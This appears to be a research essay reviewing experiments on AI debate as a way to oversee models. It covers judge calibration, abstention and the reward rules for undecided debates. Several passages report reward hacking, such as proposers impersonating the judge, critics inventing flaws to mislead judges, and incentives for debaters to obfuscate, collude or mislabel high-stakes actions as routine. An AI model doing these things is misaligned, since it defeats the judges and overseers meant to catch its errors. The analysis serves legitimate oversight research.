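Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, measured confidence on questions about which people already held strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge 121 claims about the disease. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers. Another 448 sessions used consultancy, in which a single copy advised the judge. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent, while consultancy left it slightly lower, at 60.0 per cent.

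Rahman and colleagues summarised the judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after hearing one adviser, so debate clearly helped, but always saying 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, only slightly worse than the debate judges. The confidence scale may partly explain the poor scores. It ran from 0 to 100 for the chosen answer, although with two possible answers nobody should be less than 50 per cent sure of their choice. Overconfidence was worst above 80 per cent, where a developer would probably set the threshold for a definite verdict.

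The single-adviser sessions also show that confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. Among judges with mainstream beliefs who were wrong before and after the session, confidence grew about twice as much with one adviser as with two opponents. An opponent who can point to a mistake holds the judge's confidence down. In a debate over an obfuscated argument, the opponent can only say that a mistake exists somewhere, so the judge may react more like a judge who has heard a single adviser. Neither experiment tested this, because both used models not trained to win debates and questions that did not call for long arguments.

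### Judges too weak to benefit

Most developers would use an AI judge for training, since people cannot read many thousands of debates. Several experiments suggest that debate does not help an AI judge below a certain level of capability. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested four judges of different strength on nine sets of questions. The weakest, Gemma 7B, gained nothing from debates about an article it could not see. On questions with no hidden article, it did better alone than after a debate. These models are old, but later work found a similar pattern with newer ones.

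Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied debates with unequal roles. A proposer writes a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, both argue, and a weaker judge labels the solution correct or incorrect. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles, all with known answers. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising correct solutions and a score for recognising incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even when most solutions are correct. They compared debate with a format in which the judge hears only the proposer.

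| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (not significant) |

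In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Debate cut the share of wrong solutions that these judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when there was a critic. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the transcripts behind correct verdicts and found that the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82 per cent of cases without a critic. With a critic, it did so in only 16 to 31 per cent of cases and treated the critic's opinion as testimony to summarise.

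Even the judges that benefit may be following the critic more than the argument. In the same team's later post, *When does debate help a weak judge*, the judge in the stronger Qwen pairing has a recall (roughly the share of cases it labels correctly) of 0.875 when the critic is right and 0.466 when the critic is wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains part of the drop, and the judge and critic may share blind spots because they come from the same family of models. Still, the team suspects that the judge mostly accepts what the critic says without evaluating it.

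This is discouraging for abstention. In a debate over an obfuscated argument, the critic cannot find the flaw either, so it has no advantage to pass on to the judge. If the critic gives up and agrees with the proposer, a judge that follows it will approve the wrong answer with no sign of doubt. If the critic objects without evidence, the same judge may reject a sound argument just as readily. Elasky and colleagues did not test this and do not think the theory of obfuscated arguments applies directly to their format.

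A commenter on the post objected that the format is hardly adversarial, since the critic may agree, and that macro-F1 might favour debate. The team replied with plain accuracy figures, which show smaller gains, of 2.5 to 11 points, in the five combinations of models and subject where it had claimed an effect. The floor is also less clear-cut than results from five or eight combinations suggest. In the experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, reading a debate lowered the accuracy of the small Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent and raised that of GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. But accuracy also fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model than Gemma, though that drop could be chance.

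### Hard questions and confident errors

In the 100-debate example, the judge is right on half of the long debates. Real judges can do worse. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* used 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models had disagreed and exactly one was right. Each model defended its answer for up to five turns before a weaker judge, either GPT-4o-mini or Gemma-3-4B. The judges averaged 49.2 per cent accuracy, while guessing between the two answers would have averaged 50. Judges who instead read the two models' separate arguments averaged 57.0 per cent, so the exchange itself seems to have made judges less accurate.

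The average does not show how results differed between easier and harder questions. On the hardest set, drawn from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the debate judges were right only 33 to 44 per cent of the time in all four combinations of judge and debaters, so they preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one. A developer would have done better to ignore all of those verdicts, but an ordinary confidence threshold would have helped only if the judges had been less sure of them.

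The researchers proposed a different format, in which the two models look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. Judges averaged 62.1 per cent with this format. Its advantage came from the weakest judges, and with one pair of models stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate. This fits the idea that a judge must be fairly capable before it can learn anything from watching two experts argue.

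The collaborative format also suggests that a judge could rule when the two models agree and abstain when they still differ. This rule would have left about a dozen debates undecided and accepted nearly all the mistakes. The models agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted the agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. Its accuracy was about 63 per cent, so more than 200 of its roughly 230 errors must have been answers on which both models had settled. The researchers call these agreement traps.

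The models' own confidence would not have exposed the traps either. The researchers asked each model to rate its confidence as high, medium or low, counted these as 75, 50 and 25 per cent, and calculated a score in the same way as the Brier score. A model that always chose "high" would score about 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong. GLM-4.6, one of the four models, scored about 0.07 when it ended with the right answer and 0.54 when it ended with the wrong one, so it must have claimed high confidence nearly every time.

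### Whether AI judges abstain when they may

In all of these experiments, judges were asked to choose between answers. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) explicitly allowed judges to declare a tie. They collected questions on which people disagree, such as whether there are parallel universes, whether someone in a story is to blame for an accident, and whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. Two copies of a model argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and a third copy decided the outcome. When asked the questions directly, the five models tested were often neutral. As judges, they mostly took a side and tended to keep their initial view whatever the debaters said.

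The design cannot show whether a judge abstains on the debates it would get wrong, because none of the questions has an agreed right answer. The results do show that a model may not use a third verdict even when offered one. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) had already let a debate judge report even odds, but it labelled both even splits and unreadable replies "No Answer", so readers cannot tell doubt from bad formatting.

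Experiments with AI judges outside debate found similar results. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) tested panels of AI judges that could explicitly answer "not sure", an option modelled on the practice of human wargame umpires. No judge used it in 1,511 individual rulings. The lowest confidence any judge reported was 0.56, and the average was 0.76. The researchers also expected disagreement within a panel to mark unstable rulings, but the correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.02.

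*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes one reason a confidence threshold fails. A judge may read evidence that partly supports and partly refutes a claim, yet settle on one answer and feel sure of it. The mixed evidence is a reason to withhold a verdict, but the judge's confidence doesn't reflect it. The paper proposes that a separate controller decide whether the verdict stands. In a debate, such a controller could count the unchecked claims the conclusion depends on, and mark the argument for F as undecided however confident the judge is.

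Such a controller reduces coverage and may discard good verdicts. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) examined a system in which fixed rules could change an AI judge's verdict on a factual claim to "not enough information". Across ten judges, the rules removed a correct verdict more than twice as often as they produced one. In one set of claims, they lowered accuracy from 71 to 65 per cent. Larger judges did not abstain less than smaller ones. According to the paper, a verdict that nobody can trace to a passage is of little use to a reader even when it is right. Roughly the same reasoning supports requiring a complete argument in debate.

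Some evidence suggests that AI judges' doubt can be useful. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked a panel of AI judges to predict which of two versions would do better in an A/B test, a trial in which companies show each version to a random group of users. When the panel predicted every test, its agreement with the results had a kappa of 0.14, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the panel ruled only if one version won the vote by a wide margin, it ruled on 49 per cent of tests and kappa rose to 0.29. The researchers labelled the result exploratory because they had tried several margins. It is unclear why a split vote was informative here but not in *Thumb on the scale*. It may matter that A/B tests are settled by measurement and that nobody was trying to persuade this panel.

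Calibrating a judge on questions with known answers can also control its errors, but the judge then leaves some questions undecided, and a weaker judge leaves more. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), AI judges marked other models' answers and could abstain to keep within a chosen risk level. At a risk level of 20 per cent, the larger judges ruled on more than 80 per cent of the answers that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to two hard sets of questions, while the smallest judge ruled on fewer than 15 per cent. When a stronger, 70-billion-parameter model supplied the answers, every judge ruled on fewer, and on one of the sets the best judge ruled on only 53 per cent. Debate is meant to help judges assess stronger models like this one, but these judges had no debaters to help them.

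### The missing test

No published experiment appears to let debate judges answer "cannot tell" on questions with known answers while also including arguments that nobody can check and reporting accuracy against coverage.

Such a test needs two kinds of question. In the first, the honest debater has a short case that the judge can check. In the second, each side has only a long argument, and the researchers know which one contains an error because they planted it. The right verdict on the second kind is "undecided", whichever side is correct. Removing these questions beforehand would defeat the purpose of the test. *Split the Labor* (2026) had this problem in another setting. Its data excluded every case with no determinable answer, so it could not measure the benefit of abstention and made no claim about it.

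Each judge should first name a winner and then say whether to let the verdict stand. Recording both answers shows how often the judge would have been right on the debates it left undecided. If the withdrawn verdicts are right about half the time, the judge is giving up guesses, but if they are right 80 per cent of the time, it is throwing away useful information. In the fact-checking system, the researchers saw the damage done by the rules only when they compared verdicts from before and after the rules were applied.

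*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems on medical records, defines two error rates that would suit debate. The over-commitment rate is the share of cases without a definite answer in which the system gives one anyway, and the over-abstention rate is the share of cases with a definite answer in which it gives none. Applied to the 100 debates, they separate judges that coverage cannot tell apart:

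| What the judge leaves undecided | Over-commitment | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 long debates | 0% | 0% |
| 30 debates at random | 70% | 30% |
| 30 of the short debates | 100% | 43% |

One hundred debates would be too few for a real study. If 30 of them ended undecided, the measured accuracy of the withdrawn verdicts would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. With 300 debates and 90 undecided verdicts, the margin would be about 10 points, which is small enough to distinguish 50 per cent accuracy from 80.

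Researchers would also have to repeat the test with debaters who have learned from the judge's earlier verdicts. Kenton and colleagues, who trained models through debate in 2026, expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. A judge that abstains on the right debates at first may stop doing so once the debaters have had many rounds to learn which arguments make it confident. They might also learn which ones make it abstain, so researchers should let them choose how long to make their arguments, and should plot coverage and accuracy during training.

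## What an undecided debate pays, and what that teaches the model being trained

Debaters will learn to make a judge abstain only if an undecided debate gives them a higher reward than the verdict they would otherwise get. Researchers who only measure judges can set undecided debates aside and count them later, but developers who train on debates have to give each undecided debate a reward or leave it out. Both choices affect what the policy learns.

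Suppose a win pays +1 and a loss −1. A developer could treat a debate with no winner in at least four ways:

| Rule for an undecided debate | Proposer gets | Critic gets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero to both | 0 | 0 |
| Drop the debate | nothing, and the debate does not enter training | the same |
| Penalty to both | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Loss for the proposer | −1 | +1 |

The penalty could be any size, and 0.5 keeps the arithmetic simple.

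The zero rule, which gives both debaters nothing when the judge is undecided, is closest to what existing designs imply. Anthropic's logit-difference reward gives both sides zero when the judge is at even odds. Bowman's cautious judge would therefore give a debater nothing for arguing better without making a complete case. The vote-share reward of Kenton and colleagues gives each side 0.5 for an even split. This is the same rule on a different scale, because the two sides' rewards always add up to the same total. A judge who tosses a coin when forced to rule has the same effect on average, with more noise.

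### Playing for a draw

A debater with a 30 per cent chance of winning has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4. Under the zero rule a draw is worth 0, so this debater gains by making the question impossible to settle. Under the penalty rule a draw is worth −0.5, so it does better to argue on. In general, a debater does better with an undecided verdict worth *u* whenever its chance of winning is below (1 + *u*)/2. When *u* is 0, the threshold is 50 per cent, so whichever side is behind gains from a draw. When *u* is −0.5, the threshold falls to 25 per cent.

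A debater can act on this temptation by using obfuscated arguments, because it can produce them without the other debater's help. The opponent had a 70 per cent chance of winning, and it cannot stop its expected reward falling from 0.4 to 0.

A penalty to both sides weakens the temptation but ends the zero-sum game, so the debaters can gain together. In a stalemate each loses 0.5, and both do better if they move the argument to a small point the judge can check, even one irrelevant to the answer. Each then has an even chance of winning, for an average reward of 0. Coverage goes up, but the extra verdicts don't show which answer is right. Kenton and colleagues note in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. They plan to start with models that do not collude and train them in a way that gives them no reason to begin, but a shared penalty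 would give them a reason.

The penalty also falls on honest debaters. If only a long argument supports the correct answer, the honest side gets −0.5 even if it argues as well as anyone could. A debater with a 20 per cent chance of winning has an expected score of −0.6, so it gains 0.1 by making the question too confusing for the judge to settle, while its opponent's expected score falls from 0.6 to −0.5. Raising the penalty to 1 removes this incentive, but then an honest debater with a hard question scores as badly as a liar whom the judge has caught.

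Counting undecided debates as losses for the proposer keeps the game zero-sum, but then the critic, rather than the proposer, benefits when the judge can't decide. Suppose the proposer would win 90 per cent of the debates the judge settles. The critic expects −0.8 from a settled debate and gets +1 from an unsettled one, so it does better by keeping the judge unsure, however good the answer is. Critics in the runs of Kenton and colleagues tried something like this even under forced choice. One of their two main strategies was to quibble over ambiguities in the wording of a problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. If undecided debates went to the critic, a quibble could win the full reward just by leaving the judge undecided. Prover-estimator debate avoids the problem by rewarding both sides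 according to how accurate the estimator's probabilities are.

Developers could instead penalize only the debater responsible for the confusion. Kenton and colleagues reduce the reward for a critique or rebuttal in proportion to how far it exceeds its word limit. Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters in July 2026, suggest heavily penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that its critique was spurious. These penalties work when the fault is visible, but an obfuscated argument is harder to punish because nobody can tell whether its length is a trick or whether the true answer requires it.

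Kenton and colleagues' training method suggests a partial remedy. They hold the earlier turns of a debate fixed and sample several versions of the next one. If only one of eight critiques of the same solution leaves the judge undecided, that critique is probably the cause. If all eight do, the solution is more likely the cause. They used the method to train the two roles together, but a developer could also use it to decide which role to penalize.

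### Why zero is not neutral

An undecided debate with a reward of zero can still change the policy when developers score each attempt against the average of its group of eight, as Wells and colleagues did for proposer and critic separately. Training makes attempts above the average more likely and attempts below it less likely, so the effect of an undecided debate depends on how the other seven attempts turned out.

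Suppose the proposer wins five of the eight debates, loses one and leaves two undecided. Under the zero rule, its average score is (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5, so each undecided debate scores 0.5 below average. On a harder question, it wins one, loses five and leaves two undecided. Its average is then −0.5, so each undecided debate scores 0.5 above average. Training therefore encourages obscurity on hard questions and discourages it on easy ones, where the policy can usually win without it.

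| Rule | Undecided attempt against the average: 5 wins, 2 undecided, 1 loss | Undecided attempt against the average: 1 win, 2 undecided, 5 losses |
|---|---|---|
| Zero to both | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Drop the debate | no effect | no effect |
| Penalty of 0.5 to both | −0.875 | +0.125 |
| Loss for the proposer | −1.25 | −0.25 |

Even the penalty slightly encourages obscurity on the hard question. It would have to be larger than 0.67 to prevent this, because the proposer averages −0.67 across the six settled debates. If the proposer had lost all six, the penalty would have to be a full point.

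Under the zero rule, the critic's rewards are the reverse of the proposer's. On the easy question the critic averages −0.5, so a critique that leaves the judge undecided scores 0, which is 0.5 above its average. Training therefore encourages one of the two roles to be obscure on any lopsided question. When a single model plays both roles, as in the experiments of Wells and colleagues and of Kenton and colleagues, a habit it learns as critic might also appear in its answers, though nobody seems to have tested this.

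Some of this encouragement may be useful. On a hard question, the undecided answers may be right half of the time and the losing ones almost never, so a policy that moves from losing answers to undecided ones becomes more accurate. The encouragement is harmful when the policy can change the verdict without changing the answer. A wrong answer to the hard question scores 0.5 below average if the judge can check its defence, but 0.5 above average if the defence is obscure. A policy that switches to the obscure defence has learned nothing about the question and has made its mistake harder to catch.

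If all eight debates end undecided, each one's reward equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question. If the judge guessed instead, training would push the policy towards whatever the few debates that won by luck contained. Undecided verdicts avoid this, but the policy's behaviour on such questions then depends on what it learns elsewhere.

### Which answers each rule favours

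The payoffs also affect which answers the policy gives. Suppose it can answer a set of questions in two styles. The better answers need a long argument, so the judge settles only 40 per cent of the debates about them, but they win 90 per cent of those. The plainer answers are cruder but easier to check, so the judge settles 95 per cent of the debates about them, and they win 70 per cent of those.

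The average reward is the share of debates settled times the margin of wins over losses in those debates, plus the share undecided times the reward for an undecided debate. If that reward is zero, the better answers average 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.32, and the plainer ones average 0.95 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.38, so the policy learns to give the plainer answers. A third kind of answer is wrong but has an obfuscated defence. The judge settles only 10 per cent of the debates about these answers, but they win 85 per cent of those, because the critic cannot find the flaw and the judge rules mainly when it has been fooled.

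| Rule | Better answers | Plainer answers | Obfuscated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero to both | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Drop the debate | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Penalty of 0.5 to both | 0.02 | 0.36 | −0.38 |
| Loss for the proposer | −0.28 | 0.33 | −0.83 |

None of these rules ranks the three kinds of answer correctly. Dropping undecided debates ranks the better answers first, because the policy loses nothing for the 60 per cent that the judge cannot settle, but for the same reason it ranks the obfuscated wrong answers well above the plainer ones. It also leaves less training data on the better answers, since only 400 of every 1,000 debates about them are used, compared with 950 for the plainer ones.

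Counting an undecided debate as a loss for the proposer goes furthest the other way. It penalises obfuscated answers more than any other rule does, and it gives plainer answers an average reward 0.61 higher than better ones, about ten times the gap under the zero rule. A developer who used it could easily mistake the result for progress. As the policy moved from better answers to plainer ones, coverage would rise from 40 to 95 per cent and the average reward would rise too. If the win rates reflect how often the answers are right, accuracy would meanwhile fall from 90 to 70 per cent.

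Giving the proposer a small bonus for an undecided debate would fix the order in this example. Any bonus between about 0.11 and 0.36 puts the better answers first and the obfuscated ones last. At 0.2, the three kinds earn 0.44, 0.39 and 0.25. But to choose the bonus, the developer would have to know how often the judge settles each kind of debate, which is hard to find out where nobody knows the right answers. With a bonus of 0.2, any proposer with less than a 60 per cent chance of winning would also prefer an undecided debate.

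Forcing the judge to choose can also help a little here. If it rules for the better answer in 55 per cent of the debates it would have left undecided, the average reward for better answers rises from 0.32 to 0.38, which almost closes the gap.

Developers may apply a burden of proof without calling it one. Kenton and colleagues told their judge to treat a solution as incorrect if it cited an advanced theorem without proving it. Undergraduate-level facts needed no proof, and the judge decided which results counted as advanced. The researchers also warned the proposer that the judge might be less capable and would rely on the proposer's explanation. These precautions are sensible because a model can invent theorems, a risk Kenton and colleagues mention. But under these rules, a correct solution that cites a real advanced theorem without proving it should lose to a longer elementary one, or to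 a wrong answer whose mistake the judge misses.

### Whether instructions can counter the payoffs

Training may override an instruction telling debaters to be clear and not to play for a draw. In one experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give a wrong final answer, hide a subtle mistake in the solution and make it convincing. At first it obeyed, sometimes clumsily, and one solution mentioned that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. By late in training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked about as high as that of a proposer with normal instructions. The researchers suggest that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than defending a deliberate mistake.

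They also instructed a critic to push a deliberately weakened judge towards the wrong conclusion. The critic invented arithmetic errors and flaws, the judge believed them, and training did not correct the habit, because the inventions won debates. The proposer's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. In these runs, models kept following an instruction only when doing so was rewarded. They would probably also stop following an instruction not to obscure the question when obscuring it is rewarded.

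One of their prompts comes close to telling a critic how to handle an obfuscated argument. A critic that found no mistake was supposed to point the judge to the part that most deserved attention, without calling the solution correct, since it might have missed something. That is an honest response for a debater who suspects an error but cannot find it. By the end of training, though, critics with this prompt behaved just like those told to confirm correct solutions.

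In a further test, Kenton and colleagues held the proposer fixed and based the critic's reward on the truth instead of on winning. In one version, they rewarded the critic for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, and it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too noisy or too hard to persuade. Either way, the model could recognise correct solutions more easily than it could persuade the judge of them, and a debate rewards only persuasion. Both versions needed the correct answers, so developers could not use them on the questions for which they want debate.

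### What happened in training

The experiments of Wells and colleagues are the clearest case of training with a three-way verdict. The debaters were copies of the language model Qwen3-30B, working on the harder problems from a standard set of competition mathematics. With the main judge, a smaller model called Llama 3.1 8B, the proposer's accuracy rose to a level between those of a proposer trained without a critic and one trained on the correct answers. With a stronger judge, the three proposers' accuracies were indistinguishable.

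In the longer version of the debate, the smaller judge's tendency to reject correct solutions became pronounced after the first 50 training steps. Wells and colleagues blame the game's design, because the critic had the last word and always gained by attacking, never by being honest. They also wonder whether the three verdicts were defined appropriately for this setting and whether redefining them would reduce the problem. They give the judge a point for accepting a correct solution or rejecting a wrong one and nothing for any other verdict, so a judge that withheld judgment on a solution it could not check would score no better than one that got it wrong.

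The rewards in these debates were zero-sum, so an undecided verdict could not penalise both sides, and one that treated them equally had to give each a reward of zero. A proposer that usually loses therefore gains by leaving the judge undecided. If it loses seven debates in eight, at −1 each, and leaves the eighth undecided, the undecided attempt scores 0.875 above its average. The more often the judge rejects correct solutions, the larger this gain. The rise in accuracy suggests that any incentive to be obscure was not the dominant influence on training. But competition problems have short solutions, which give a proposer few chances to be obscure.

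Kenton and colleagues concentrated on reward hacking, in which a policy earns more reward without doing the task better. They measured it by how well the judge's verdicts matched the correct answers. In runs without a critic, the match worsened steadily. The proposer impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90 per cent of solutions by 30 per cent of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. The judge's write-ups shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Such a judge would be unlikely to abstain even if it could, since it no longer checks enough to notice what it has not checked. With a critic, the match stayed close for much longer.

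They also found that reward hacking carries over easily to new problems. When they cut the number of training problems to a fifth, the policy's gains in judge reward carried over better than its gains in mathematics did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. Similarly, a policy that learned on a few hard questions that a long, tangled defence makes the judge abstain, and so avoids a loss, might begin to write such defences on every question.

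A post titled *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* reports a similar contrast in a game based on the 2018 digit experiment. Agents showed small parts of an image to a judge that did not learn. As the agents became more capable, the judge's accuracy fell when it heard from only one of them but stayed level in debates. But debate barely beat the simpler method of combining the judge's guesses over many randomly chosen parts of the image.

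Prover-estimator debate has so far fared worse in training. Guan and Hou trained copies of small Llama models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the reading questions from QuALITY. They updated the estimator at every step and the prover at every fifth. The estimator's accuracy stayed at about 60 per cent, the prover's average reward stayed negative or close to zero, and the prover barely changed from its starting model. In a sample debate from one of the trained models, the estimator gave every claim a probability near 50 per cent even though it was given the passage, and the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

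The protocol should penalize an estimator that assigns 50 per cent to every claim, which is in effect always undecided. A prover that knows a claim is true gains 0.5 by betting against such an estimate. The prover did not make these gains, which suggests that it had not learned to tell which subclaims were true or that the reward was too noisy to teach it. Guan and Hou call the failure structural, not merely a matter of scale, but the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and little supervision of how the prover split its claims. They also say that their results do not refute the theory. The experiment did not quite test the game that the theorem describes, because the estimator was rewarded for accurate probabilities, whereas the theorem assumes that its reward is the negative of the prover's. The experiment also included no planted obfuscated arguments.

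In Guan and Hou's comparison runs without training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, and the scoring recorded a Brier score of zero, the score for a perfect prediction. They noticed this and discounted those results. If a reward had worked the same way, the estimator's best strategy would have been to give no valid probability. Kenton and colleagues guarded against a similar problem by replacing a debater's whole reward with −1 if its reasoning was not in a valid format, and by giving a negative reward for a missing final answer.

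### Experiments that imitate training

Gould and colleagues, at Arcadia Alignment, did no training. For each question they sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They then worked out which solutions a proposer would pick if it chose the one the judge rated best out of several. Because the models were already strong, the researchers used 28 questions in programming, visual reasoning and formal mathematics that left room to improve. On programming questions, the solutions chosen by the judge's score alone were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. A rebuttal helped on programming and visual reasoning but reduced accuracy on the formal proofs.

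Their judge gave a probability that the proposer should win, so no debate ended undecided. They chose this because sampling a judge's verdict five times might have left many solutions tied at five votes out of five, and the method cannot choose between ties. Undecided verdicts would create more ties. On a hard question, most of the 50 solutions might score exactly zero, and the choice among them would be random.

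Arcadia Alignment also found that choosing the critic's best arguments did not detectably change the proposer's accuracy, compared with using an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from their preliminary runs, in which a critic that did not train gave no benefit. The two results may not conflict, since Arcadia's method had too much sampling noise to detect a small gain and its questions may have been too easy to need a better critic. If a fixed critic does prove good enough, undecided debates become easier to handle, because the critic cannot learn to seek draws and a developer could choose the proposer's payoff without keeping the game zero-sum.

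*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers a way to compare payoff rules by measuring how much more an AI earns by arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge gives 80 per cent to an AI that argues for the truth and 60 per cent to one that argues for a falsehood, the difference between the natural logarithms of those figures is about 0.29. The paper argues against evaluating a method by the judge's accuracy. A judge that believed whatever a model told it would be accurate as long as the model happened to be truthful, but the model would earn as much for a lie as for the truth.

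They tested the measure on 100 grade-school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and five AI set-ups as debaters, some of which had a calculator that the judge lacked. Debate gave truth the largest advantage of the methods they tested, while consultancy did worse than a judge who heard no arguments. More persuasive AIs increased truth's advantage in debate but not in consultancy. This fits Arnesen and colleagues' finding that training debaters to win made their judge more accurate, while training consultants did not. The benchmark involves no training, and the AIs argue for whichever answer the researchers assign.

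When sides are assigned, different rules for scoring undecided debates can leave the same gap between the honest and dishonest sides' average scores. In the earlier example of a judge who may abstain, the honest side wins 49 per cent of debates, the dishonest side wins 9 per cent and 42 per cent stay undecided. Under the zero rule, the honest side averages 0.40 and the dishonest side −0.40, a gap of 0.80. A penalty of 0.5 lowers both averages by 0.21, so the gap stays at 0.80. If undecided debates count against the proposer, an honest proposer averages −0.02 and a dishonest one −0.82, which again leaves a gap of 0.80. Only dropping the undecided debates changes the gap, to about 1.38.

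The rules look alike here because honest and dishonest proposers leave the judge undecided equally often. They differ when true answers take longer to defend than false ones, or when debaters learn to change how often the judge abstains. A test with assigned sides and untrained debaters will therefore miss most of the differences between the rules in training.

### The comparison nobody has published

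No published training run appears to compare forced choice with an undecided option while keeping everything else the same. Kenton and colleagues came closest with preliminary runs that allowed draws, but they report no figures, do not state the reward for a draw, and compare those runs only with the baseline that had no critic.

The reward for a draw might explain why draws did no better than that baseline. The proposer was right on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the problems in the main runs, so the critic was probably losing most of the debates. If each side received 0.5 for a draw, the critic had a reason to seek one whenever the solution was correct. If it succeeded, the reward for correct solutions would have fallen from near 1 to 0.5 while wrong solutions still received close to 0. That would have roughly halved the gap in reward between correct and wrong solutions. This is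 a guess, and many other causes could produce the same result.

Testing the four rules would be inexpensive by the field's standards. Wells and colleagues put the cost of a 100-step run at about $250, so four rules with three random seeds each would cost about $3,000, plus a few forced-choice runs for comparison. The test would need harder problems than theirs, since few debates about short solutions would end undecided. It would also need the correct answers, hidden from training, so that the researchers could see whether right and wrong answers go undecided equally often and whether that changes as the debaters learn. Three seeds might still be too few. Kenton and colleagues pooled several runs each of debate and the baseline to show that debate did better by only about two percentage points, and the differences between payoff rules could be even smaller.

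## What to do with high-stakes questions that debate leaves undecided

Once a system is in use, someone still has to allow or refuse each action that debate leaves undecided. Developers who look only at the overall share of undecided debates can badly misjudge how often this happens with high-stakes actions. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions a day, of which 950 are routine, such as renaming a file, and 50 are high-stakes, such as changing the software that runs a power station.

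| Actions | Number | Undecided | Share undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 950 | 38 | 4% |
| High-stakes | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| All | 1,000 | 68 | 6.8% |

The judge has ruled on only 20 of the 50 actions that could do serious harm, even though overall coverage is 93.2 per cent. Coverage can also improve while supervision of these actions gets worse. If the undecided share falls to 2 per cent for routine actions and rises to 80 per cent for high-stakes ones, the overall undecided share drops from 6.8 to 5.9 per cent, but the judge settles only 10 high-stakes debates.

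Developers can avoid this mistake by reporting the two rates separately or by weighting each action by its stakes. If one high-stakes action matters as much as 100 routine ones, the weighted undecided share is about 51 per cent. Either way, someone has to sort the actions by stakes before the debates begin, and a proposer that would gain from less scrutiny has a reason to describe a high-stakes action as routine.

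### Uneven coverage in other AI systems

Nobody seems to have measured this effect in debate, but researchers have found it in other systems that abstain. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested classifiers on five image and text datasets, letting each one abstain when its confidence fell below a threshold. Average accuracy rose as the classifiers abstained more, but most of the gain went to groups on which they were already accurate. In one task, the classifier had to say how two sentences were logically related. When it answered only half the cases, its accuracy rose from 65 to 75 per cent on the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent on the next worst. In another task, which used photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy on the worst group fell as the classifier abstained more, because it was most confident where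 it was wrong.

One of the five datasets shows how the neglected group can be the one that matters most. The task is to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and then do badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube. Some of those patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

A low error rate can also hide low coverage. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) tested image classifiers with a threshold set so that they would answer about 80 per cent of the time. On bird photographs with sometimes misleading backgrounds, coverage of the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points lower than coverage overall. A different confidence score cut this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by about 2 points. On a second dataset, it raised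 the error rate by about 4 points and narrowed the gap for only two of the three models. The paper does not report an error rate for any group with fewer than 25 answers. By that standard, a developer could not report the judge's accuracy on the 20 high-stakes debates it settled. Even if the judge got 19 of them right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 76 to 99 per cent.

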